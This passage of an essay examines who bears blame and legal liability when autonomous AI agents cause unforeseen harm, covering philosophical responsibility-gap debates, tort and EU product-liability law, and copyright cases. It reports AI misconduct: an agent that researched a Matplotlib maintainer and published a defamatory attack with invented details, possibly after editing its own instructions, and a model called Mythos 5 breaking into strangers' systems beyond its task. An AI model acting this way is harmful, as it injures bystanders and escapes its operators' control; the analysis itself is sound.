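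Robert Sparrow reached the opposite practical conclusion in 2007, arguing that it is unethical to use weapons that select their own targets. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. The more autonomous a system is, Sparrow wrote, the more it can make choices "other than those predicted or encouraged by its programmers" (quoted in Johnson 2014, *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*), and at some point the programmers can no longer be held responsible for the results. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Sparrow also ruled out the commanding officer, who doesn't choose the targets, and the weapon, because a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.

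The comparison with parents is weak because a manufacturer can test thousands of copies of a weapon before releasing one, and can decide not to build it. Sparrow also accepted that a commander who knows that a weapon sometimes hits the wrong target, and deploys it anyway, may bear responsibility for the error, though Sparrow thought this became unfair once the weapon really made its own choices. This concession matters because makers and users of today's agents usually know that the agents are unpredictable.

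### What does a maker have to foresee?

Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, or when, but is still to blame because they could foresee a bite. The second premise is plausible if "predict" means predicting the particular act, but blame usually requires only that people could foresee the type of harm.

Makers of language models are also better able to foresee what their systems will do than those Matthias had in mind. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so developers can run the same model many times and, as Jones and colleagues showed, estimate how often it will do something rare. Agents that keep notes or edit their own instructions are closer to the machines Matthias described, since what they write changes what they do next.

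This reply needs a limit, because anyone who releases a product can foresee that "something bad" might happen, and if that were enough, people would be to blame for every accident. A sensible test is whether a maker who foresaw the type of harm would have known what precaution to take. The risk that an agent may email strangers passes this test, since the AI Village's organisers could have required approval for such emails, and later did. The risk that an agent may upset someone is too vague to suggest any precaution except not running agents at all.

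Other critics attack the first premise. In a paper Johnson describes, Santoro and colleagues point out that people are often held responsible for outcomes they couldn't control. Their clearest support comes from strict liability, the legal rule that makes a company pay for some kinds of damage even if it took every care. But that rule compensates victims without establishing that anyone was to blame. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that responsibility for dangerous products comes with being an engineer. Their argument is more promising, because engineers who can't control what a product does once a customer has it usually had a say in whether it was ready to sell.

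### Blame for an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road. We still blame the driver, because they could have left the car at home earlier that evening. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacks control or knowledge at the time of the harm may still be responsible because of something they did earlier, when they had both. In the same way, a company might be to blame for releasing a system whose behaviour it couldn't predict.

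Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the risk at the earlier time. The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised this difficulty in 2005 with the example of Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately makes himself rude to become popular. Decades later, Jeff is a manager and lays off employees with no regard for their feelings. We want to blame Jeff, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs.

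A developer who knows that a system is unpredictable is more like the driver than like Jeff. The developer can't say what will go wrong but knows that their forecast is unreliable, which is a reason to test more, release to fewer people or keep a way to stop the system. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 is a mild example. The company chose the more usable of two versions, knowing that it had scored slightly worse on safety tests, though those scores gave little reason to expect that the model would break into strangers' systems.

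Sometimes the earlier decision was reasonable too. Suppose a developer tests a medical system thoroughly, publishes its error rate and releases it because it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. The system then makes a fatal mistake of a kind nobody had seen. The developer may have done nothing blameworthy, either on the day of the mistake or earlier.

### Is harm without blame a problem?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller don't find such cases worrying. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. They argue that society may accept such failures from machines if the machines reduce overall risk, each person's risk is as small as possible, and the permitted failure rate is as low as technology allows.

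Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some harms without blame are acceptable, but object that saying so comes close to begging the question. Engineers have a fairly settled idea of reasonable care for a bridge, but the dispute over systems that surprise their makers, and whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together, is largely about what reasonable care would be.

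In a 2022 article, *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?*, Peter Königs argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps haven't explained clearly when they occur or shown why they would be bad. An obvious answer to the second challenge is in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's paper, which lists several harms. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and angry people may look for a scapegoat. Königs thinks worries about bad consequences can be defused, and a company may indeed take care for fear of lawsuits or lost customers even if no individual there would deserve blame. But he leaves open what to say to victims who have been compensated and still want somebody to answer for what happened.

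Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, in which case no blame is missing, or somebody deserves indirect blame for how they designed, built or regulated the machine. They think the real danger is a "control gap". People control their acts by responding to reasons, including moral ones, and an autonomous machine has a control gap if it doesn't imitate this well enough to keep its risks acceptable, whoever is to blame. Mythos 5 fits this description well, because signs that it was attacking real people barely changed what it did. The proposal usefully directs attention to the machine before it does harm. But it leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision also determines which harms are blameless.

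### Too many candidates

Maximilian Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a partly automated car shows how this could be true. It involves a driver, a car manufacturer, separate companies that supply the digital systems and the machine learning, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Political theorists have called this "the problem of many hands" since 1980, and it arises in any large bureaucracy, even one that doesn't use machines that learn.

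Kiener's view explains why people arguing over an AI accident can almost always find more people to blame, but not how to divide the blame among them, which Kiener sees as the real difficulty. If nine people each did something slightly careless, each can truthfully say that eight others did too.

Trystan Goetze suggests that some of those people should accept responsibility without being to blame. The idea comes from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. We'd expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would, and to want to do something for the family. Goetze argues that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with their systems in a similar way and should respond to the harm those systems cause. That seems right for someone who built a system and watched it hurt people. It is less clear which of several thousand employees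 are entangled with a large model, and Goetze's account offers victims little if those employees refuse to accept responsibility.

Johnson argues that a responsibility gap would exist only if people allowed it. People decide what to build, whether to release it, and who must answer for it, and they can decide not to use machines for which nobody will answer. Johnson thinks the whole debate misunderstands how technology develops, because people who predict a gap write as if the nature of a machine settled who can be responsible for it. The argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the gap as inevitable. It helps less after an accident that happened before anybody had agreed on who should answer, and a rule that names someone in advance might name someone who doesn't deserve the blame.

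Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsibility", which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide into four:

- **Culpability** is deserving blame for a wrong. A gap appears if nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented a crash.
- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's actions to other people. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
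- **Public accountability** is the same duty for officials. Some American states have used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain its mistakes.
- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm and do good in the first place. A manager may sincerely believe that a product's effects on privacy are somebody else's concern.

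Matthias was concerned only with culpability. The other three gaps can arise even when it is clear who is to blame, and some don't require a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to close all four through "meaningful human control", which means designing both the technology and the institutions around it to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. As with the control gap, it is hard to say how much control is enough.

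### A measure of blameworthiness

Blame comes in degrees, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula for it. They compare the act $a$ that somebody chose with an alternative $a'$. Let $P_a(\varphi)$ be the probability that $a$ leads to the bad outcome $\varphi$, and $c(a)$ the cost of $a$ to the person choosing, in money, effort, danger or distress. The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

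$$db_N(a,a',\varphi)=\max\{0,\;P_a(\varphi)-P_{a'}(\varphi)\}\times\frac{N-\max\{0,\;c(a')-c(a)\}}{N}.$$

The first factor is how much the chosen act raised the risk. The second reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost more. $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs reduce the blame. The overall degree of blame is the highest value for any alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the second factor because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame Bob much.

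Suppose a developer releases an agent that has a 2% chance of seriously harming a given customer. More testing would have reduced the chance to 0.2%, at a cost of 30 units, and $N$ is 100. The difference in risk is 0.018 and the discount is 0.7, so the degree of blame for skipping the tests is about 0.013. Cancelling the release would have removed the whole risk, but if it cost 90 units, the degree of blame for not cancelling is only $0.02\times0.1=0.002$, so the developer's blame comes from skipping the tests. If $N$ were 1,000, costs would hardly count. The figures would be about 0.017 for skipping the tests and 0.018 for not cancelling, and the main complaint would be that the developer released the agent at all.

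The developer's degree of blame for harm to one particular customer is only 0.013. With 100 customers and independent risks, the chance that the agent harms at least one of them is 87% without the tests and 18% with them. The difference is 0.69, which gives a degree of blame of 0.48 after the discount. The developer is therefore far more to blame for this type of outcome than for any instance of it, even though the decision is the same.

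Even "at least one" can mislead. With 1,000 customers, an injury is almost certain without the tests and 86% likely with them, so the difference falls to 0.14. Yet skipping the tests leads to about 20 injuries instead of 2. If the outcome is "more than ten people injured", the difference is about 0.99. The formula also ignores how bad the outcome is, so a 1.8-point increase in the risk of a misspelt name counts the same as an equal increase in the risk of death. Anyone who uses it has to choose the outcome carefully and weigh its seriousness separately.

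The formula can use the probabilities a person should have believed instead of the ones they did believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a drinker who honestly thinks driving home is safe, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it can kill patients with a heart condition. They would judge the doctor by the probability the doctor should have had after reading the warning. A developer therefore can't escape blame by declining to run tests. But the formula doesn't specify what a reasonable developer would have believed, and most arguments about unforeseen harm are about that.

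The measure also gives odd results for groups. If many fishermen empty a lake, and each had good reason to think the others would overfish anyway, each gets a low score because no single fisherman made much difference, but the group scores close to 1 when treated as one agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that they don't yet know how to divide the group's blame among its members, so the formula doesn't solve Kiener's problem.

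### Adapting the definition to machines

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) adapts this kind of definition so that it can apply to an AI system's actions and so that a system could use it when deciding what to do. An action meets Beckers's control condition if it results from the program running correctly, which avoids the argument about free will. Both an act like Mythos 5's and the routine output of a simple program meet this condition, so any distinction between them has to come from the other two conditions.

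One condition for responsibility is that the action actually caused the outcome. If two assassins fire and the first bullet drops the victim out of the path of the second, the second assassin isn't responsible for the death, although firing was still blameworthy. The other condition is that the agent had an alternative that it thought would make the outcome less likely. Without one, the agent may still be responsible if some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent itself less likely to be the cause.

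Beckers adds that second possibility to cover cases like firing squads. If every member is certain that the others will shoot, no one's shot changes the probability of death. If responsibility depended only on this probability, nobody would be responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. The same could easily happen with software, since a company may run many copies of one agent, and each copy could reason that another will do the harmful thing anyway.

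Beckers uses the example of a bomb to show why the order of the two tests matters. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague's switch will set it off. The assassin can make the explosion certain by turning on a second switch. Doing so also lowers the chance that the assassin's own choice causes the explosion, from 60% to 40%. Someone who cared only about not being the cause would turn the switch on, so Beckers gives priority to making the explosion less likely.

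For degrees of responsibility, Beckers compares the action $a$ with the alternative $a''$ that makes the outcome least likely, using the one least likely to be a cause if there is a tie. With $C_a$ for the probability that the action itself causes the outcome, the degree is

$$d=\big[P_a(\varphi)-P_{a''}(\varphi)\big]+\alpha\,\max\{0,\;C_a-C_{a''}\},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much being the cause matters. A member of the firing squad scores 0 on the first term and $\alpha$ on the second.

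Beckers's definition leaves out the drawbacks of the alternatives because it defines responsibility, not blame. On this view, blame requires responsibility, but it also depends on whether the outcome was bad, what it prevented, and what drawbacks the alternatives had. The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, because the probabilities it uses are supposed to be the system's own beliefs. When the UK researchers questioned Mythos 5, it often said that an attack would harm a real person, and then it attacked. The definition gives different results depending on whether we take the model's beliefs to be the ones it stated or the ones that best explain what it did.

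### An agent attacks a Matplotlib maintainer

A case from February 2026 tests these ideas on a person who ran an agent at home. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The project had been receiving so much poor AI-generated code that it required every contribution to involve a human who understood the changes. An account calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement for a task that, Willison notes, was labelled as a good first issue for newcomers. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and have it act from their own computer. Shambaugh closed the agent's request to add the change.

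The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and personal details, and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website with Shambaugh's name in the title. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces parts of it. The agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, of being insecure about AI and of protecting a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. In a second post it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable". It later published an apology.

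About a week after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. A later post on The Shamblog quotes the operator, who described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator reported telling the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, respond to comments, and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement says that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the surrounding sentences suggest that the word "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only that it should act more professionally.

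The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and push back. The file included the lines "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Don't be an asshole", along with an invitation to revise the file as the agent learned who it was. The operator didn't know when the passages about not standing down and championing free speech had been added or changed, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions. In 2004, Matthias had already described machines that alter their own rules while running.

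None of this is certain, because the operator is unidentified and outsiders have logs only of the agent's activity on GitHub. The Shamblog shows that activity continuing at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. Based mainly on this pattern, the speed of the research and the style of the writing, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand.

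### How much is the operator to blame?

Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario doesn't matter, since easy and untraceable harassment is now possible either way. That is true of the danger to other people, but the scenario matters a good deal for blame. If the operator ordered the attack, this is an ordinary case of using a tool to hurt a stranger, and there is no gap in responsibility.

If the operator's account is accurate, they didn't foresee the attack and can fairly argue that they had no reason to. Shambaugh knew of no earlier incident of the kind, and was struck mostly by how ordinary the personality file was, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. An operator who wrote a fairly tame file had less warning than one who told an agent to be cruel.

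But the operator could foresee the type of harm well enough to take a precaution. They had told an agent to write often and publicly about its dealings with named people, and its instructions encouraged it to push back, so it was reasonable to expect a hostile post. The obvious precaution was to read posts before they went up. This would have taken almost no extra effort, because the operator had set up the blog in order to read it, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would barely reduce the blame. If the agent had rewritten its instruction file itself, the operator is less to blame for the wording and more to blame for not checking the changes.

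Not having foreseen the attack also soon stopped being an excuse. The operator knew what the agent had done once it reported the reaction, yet left it running for six days after the attack appeared and hasn't explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Goetze would presumably want more than that even from a blameless operator.

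Other people also contributed to the attack. OpenClaw's default personality file already instructed agents to modify it, and several companies supplied the models. The operator switched between these companies' models so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes it harder to blame any one company for failing to notice, and the operator is responsible for that choice too. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a blog post from a German internet research institute, distinguishes responsibility for a statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce such statements. It suggests that the second kind applies better when no human decided what the agent would say. On that basis, most of the blame falls on the operator, for running a public blog that nobody checked.

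Two of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four gaps therefore fit this case better than the culpability gap does. The operator wrote that they did not know why the agent had decided to publish the post, which is a gap in moral accountability. They also seem never to have thought that supervising the agent was their job, which is a gap in active responsibility. There was a practical gap as well, since Shambaugh could not find the operator until they chose to come forward. Matplotlib's rule about human involvement was meant to protect the quality of its code, but if the operator had followed it, Shambaugh would have had someone to complain to on the first day.

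## How does the law deal with machine acts that nobody foresaw?

If Scott Shambaugh sued the operator whose agent attacked him online, a court could order the operator to pay without deciding how much blame they deserve, because most civil lawsuits are about compensation. Whether the operator should have foreseen the attack might decide the case or hardly matter, depending on the kind of rule the court applied.

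Under negligence, people are liable if they failed to take reasonable care and somebody was hurt as a result. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula. A person is negligent if

$$B < P\times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of doing $100,000 of damage, and a human reviewer would prevent it. The expected loss is $2,000. If the reviewer costs $500, it is negligent to do without one. If the reviewer costs $5,000, it isn't, and the victim gets nothing. $P$ is the probability that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, so a danger that nobody could have known about drops out of the sum.

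Under strict liability, the owner pays the $100,000 either way. Strict liability usually covers certain products, dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities, according to *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill.

### A foreseeable harm by an odd route

In negligence cases, courts usually don't require victims to show that the defendant could have foreseen exactly what happened. Such a requirement would give the makers of unpredictable machines an easy defence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) describes an old railway case, *Bunting v. Hogsett*, in which a collision sent an engine around a circular track and into a second crash, which hurt a passenger. In a New York case from 1938, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The courts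 held that both injuries were foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted how these injuries would happen, but it is no surprise that crashes injure people nearby. The usual test is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

Judges don't always describe the risk so broadly. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty of care, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a victim who loses on that question never reaches a jury. According to Abungu, most American states still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, and most of those look closely at the particular injury. Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability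 to the jury.

Abungu wants judges to accept broad categories of risk, such as physical injury from an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse, when deciding whether an AI developer owed a duty. Juries would then examine the details. Abungu argues that developers shouldn't be able to use unpredictability as a defence, because they choose to build systems they can't interpret for the sake of better performance. This argument is persuasive about the decision to release a system but less so about its design, since nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model whose behaviour they could fully predict.

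*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on why the system failed. This would reward developers who keep good records, but the cause may be hard to establish. Even Anthropic, with full access to Mythos 5, found no definitive root cause for the break-ins.

### Animals and employees

The law on dangerous animals offers a partial comparison for machines. At common law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for any injury it causes, even if the cage was well built. A dog's owner is traditionally liable without proof of carelessness only if they knew that the dog was dangerous, although many American states have since passed stricter laws. The comparison works well in one respect, because an owner who knows the dog's disposition can be liable without foreseeing whom it will bite. But people have long experience of tigers, whereas a new model may have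 tendencies that its predecessor lacked. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so an incident involving one copy gives the developer warning about all of them, while one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs.

Under *respondeat superior*, an employer has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The rule seems to fit a company that hands work to an agent and keeps the profits. However, the employee must normally have done something legally wrong, such as driving carelessly, and the law doesn't regard a program as capable of that. The employer also usually isn't liable for acts outside the scope of the job, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wonders whether owners of rogue AI systems will use the same excuse. The operator in Shambaugh's case had told the agent to blog about its work, so it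 would be hard to argue that blogging was outside its job. Mythos 5 is a harder case because it was doing its assigned task, but on systems it was never meant to reach.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, try to keep what is useful in the employee comparison without assuming that a program has a mind. They point out that many laws depend on what somebody intended or knew, so a company might escape liability by using a program that has no intentions. They suggest that courts either treat a program as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and ask whether the people behind the program met an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In both cases, those who design, host or use the program would be liable. A company that replaces a human financial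 adviser with a program would owe its clients the same care as before.

Their main example is defamation. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This rule protects people who might otherwise be afraid to speak, but a program has no such fear. If a chatbot invents a list of someone's crimes, Ayres and Balkin would treat the case like one about a badly designed product and ask whether the chatbot's makers chose the training data carefully, tested the system and filtered its output. They would expect a user who publishes the list to have taken reasonable steps to check it. On this approach, the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh would have a weak defence, because the operator let it publish invented details that nobody had read.

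Although a program can't fear lawsuits, its developer can, and might train the model to avoid discussing any politician's crimes, including real ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a human's malicious lies just because listeners might want to hear them. This reply addresses false statements but not the potential loss of true ones. They also rely on a standard of reasonable care, which reduces the problem because a careful developer wouldn't have to pay for every mistake. However, the victim of a truly unforeseeable mistake may then get nothing.

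In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) likewise thinks existing rules are flexible enough and considers it a fallacy to treat AI systems as agents that act for nobody. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) go further than either. They would let courts weigh several factors and treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person.

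Criminal law has the most difficulty doing without intention, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that receives a lawful instruction and commits a crime while carrying it out, perhaps by hiring people online who don't know what they are helping with. The user didn't intend a crime, the hired people didn't know about one, and the law doesn't recognise the agent as having a mind. Krook proposes strict liability for users, and for the people hired, where the risk is common knowledge. Strict criminal liability is harder to defend than strict liability for damages, because a conviction is meant to express blame.

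### The new European directive

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some of these harms. The European Parliament and Council's Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853), requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the same title. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

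Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. In assessing this, judges must consider any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Andreas Matthias argued almost the opposite, that makers cannot be responsible for what such machines do. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect comes from software they still control. If continued learning changes an AI system substantially, the law treats it as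 a new product from that moment, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

Manufacturers keep one defence based on ignorance, which is to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to look. Member states may withdraw this defence for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

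How much the defence protects developers will probably depend on how courts describe the defect. No test could have revealed that Mythos 5 would enter one particular security firm's database, but researchers who later replayed its runs found that it tended to explain away signs that its targets were real. If courts treat that tendency as the defect, a developer would have to show that nobody could have found it earlier with the methods then available.

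The directive's biggest limitation is the kind of damage it covers. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Companies can't claim for their own losses, and nobody can claim for lost money or invaded privacy alone. So the security firm would get nothing under the directive, and neither would Rob Pike for an unwanted email. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, but the directive won't make it repay money that the agent loses.

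In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims outside these limits. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in negligence cases, but the Commission later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving agents have revived calls for such a law. Members of the European Parliament disagree about it. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

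### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law, known as AB 316 and codified as California Civil Code section 1714.46, leaves the state's basic rules of liability unchanged.

Air Canada had tried a similar argument in a Canadian case after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that didn't exist. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

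TechNet, an industry group, warned that AB 316 would amount to strict liability and prevent companies from arguing about foreseeability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed. The Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clearer. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

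AB 316 prevents autonomy from being an excuse by itself, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for the harm. In an example from a California Legislature analysis, a company's navigation system speeds up and hits a pedestrian. The company can't escape liability by arguing that the system decided to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to show a flaw in the design or testing. The company can also still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, and it may be able to use much the same facts to do so.

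Courts have had less than a year to interpret the statute, and the large cases of 2026 are at an early stage. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order, not damages. Seeking an order may make foreseeability easier to establish, because a company that has had several such incidents can hardly call the next one unforeseeable.

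Foreseeability is also central to a Florida lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even a law like California's would allow that defence, because the defence concerns a person's conduct rather than the machine's. US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.

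### Can a machine be an author or an inventor?

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years asking courts to recognise machines as creators. He applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. He claimed to own the picture much as an employer owns what its staff produce. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the application in 2025, holding that a human being must have created the work in the first instance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without giving reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

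The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case is not a ruling on it, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in interpreting the refusal as essentially extending the rule to the whole country. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question later. The case also left open how much a person must contribute to count as the author of a picture made with AI, because Thaler had given up any claim to be the author personally.

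An American company may have to pay for harm that its agent did unprompted, but it can't claim copyright in a picture that the agent made unprompted. The rules differ because a victim needs compensation whoever caused the injury, while copyright is meant to encourage people to create, and a program needs no encouragement. European copyright law reaches a similar result by protecting only an author's own intellectual creation, which must reflect free and creative choices. Britain's 1988 copyright act instead treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

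Thaler also sought patents for a food container and a flashing light, naming another system, DABUS, as the inventor. The European Patent Office's appeal board ruled against him in 2021, as did an American appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, because an inventor must be a person. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether applications meet the substantive requirements.

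In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed that a machine can't be an inventor, but let Thaler be named as the inventor with a note that his AI system, DABUS, had helped. It reasoned that a person who significantly influenced the result can qualify even if a machine found the solution. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and to ask whether a person conceived the invention. By that test, if someone asks a machine an open question and only recognises the value of its answer, there may be no inventor and so no patent.

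## Can the machine itself deserve blame or credit?

A machine might deserve praise for a discovery or blame for a killing, even though it can't hold a patent or go to prison. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills four of the five astronauts on board after two of them talk about disconnecting it. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay from the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) considers what it would take to convict HAL.

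Lawyers use the term *mens rea*, or guilty mind, for the mental part of a crime. On the definition Dennett quotes, it consists of a culpable purpose, a culpable belief, or negligence. It doesn't require feeling guilty. Cold-blooded murderers are no less guilty than others, and Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind.

Dennett thought many programs already had simple purposes and beliefs but lacked higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. The chess computer Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers had built in that rule. It couldn't notice a bad habit in its play and decide to drop it. By contrast, HAL remarks that it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission, so it apparently notices what it is thinking and has tried to stop.

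Language models now easily produce sentences like HAL's, so such sentences are poor evidence of the kind of self-monitoring Dennett had in mind, which can change what a system does. Mythos 5 often wrote that an attack would harm a real person and then attacked anyway.

A machine that met this condition might still have an excuse. HAL may have broken down under stress, as a person can. Its makers may have trained it so thoroughly that it could no longer think for itself. Or it may have acted under duress, because it expected disconnection to end its existence or ruin the mission. Dennett thinks removing HAL's memory was more like putting someone into a coma than killing them, but HAL may not have known it could recover.

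### Who beat Kasparov?

In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. Dennett argues that Deep Blue, not its designers, won that game. While Kasparov was attacking its king, the program calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move that Murray Campbell, one of the designers, would never have dared to consider. We may congratulate the designers, but in the same way we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents.

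That comparison undersells the designers, who wrote the program's search rules, but it's true that none of them found the winning moves. Deep Blue found them, and it seems to get the kind of credit a winning racehorse gets, as the one whose abilities produced the result. People say that the horse won, and they may admire its speed, but they don't think it has behaved well.

Dennett agrees that this falls short of full moral responsibility. Deep Blue couldn't consider cheating, so nothing it did on the board could be a misdeed. A grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life and deserve moral praise for it, but Deep Blue had no access to reasons like that.

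Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve moral praise for a right act only if they did it for the reasons that made it right. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.5 is a better candidate for praise than Deep Blue. It looked for a way around an airline's rules for a simulated customer with a death in the family, and it may have done so because of the bereavement. The dispute is over whether anything in the model amounted to caring about the customer.

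### A moral agent without a mind

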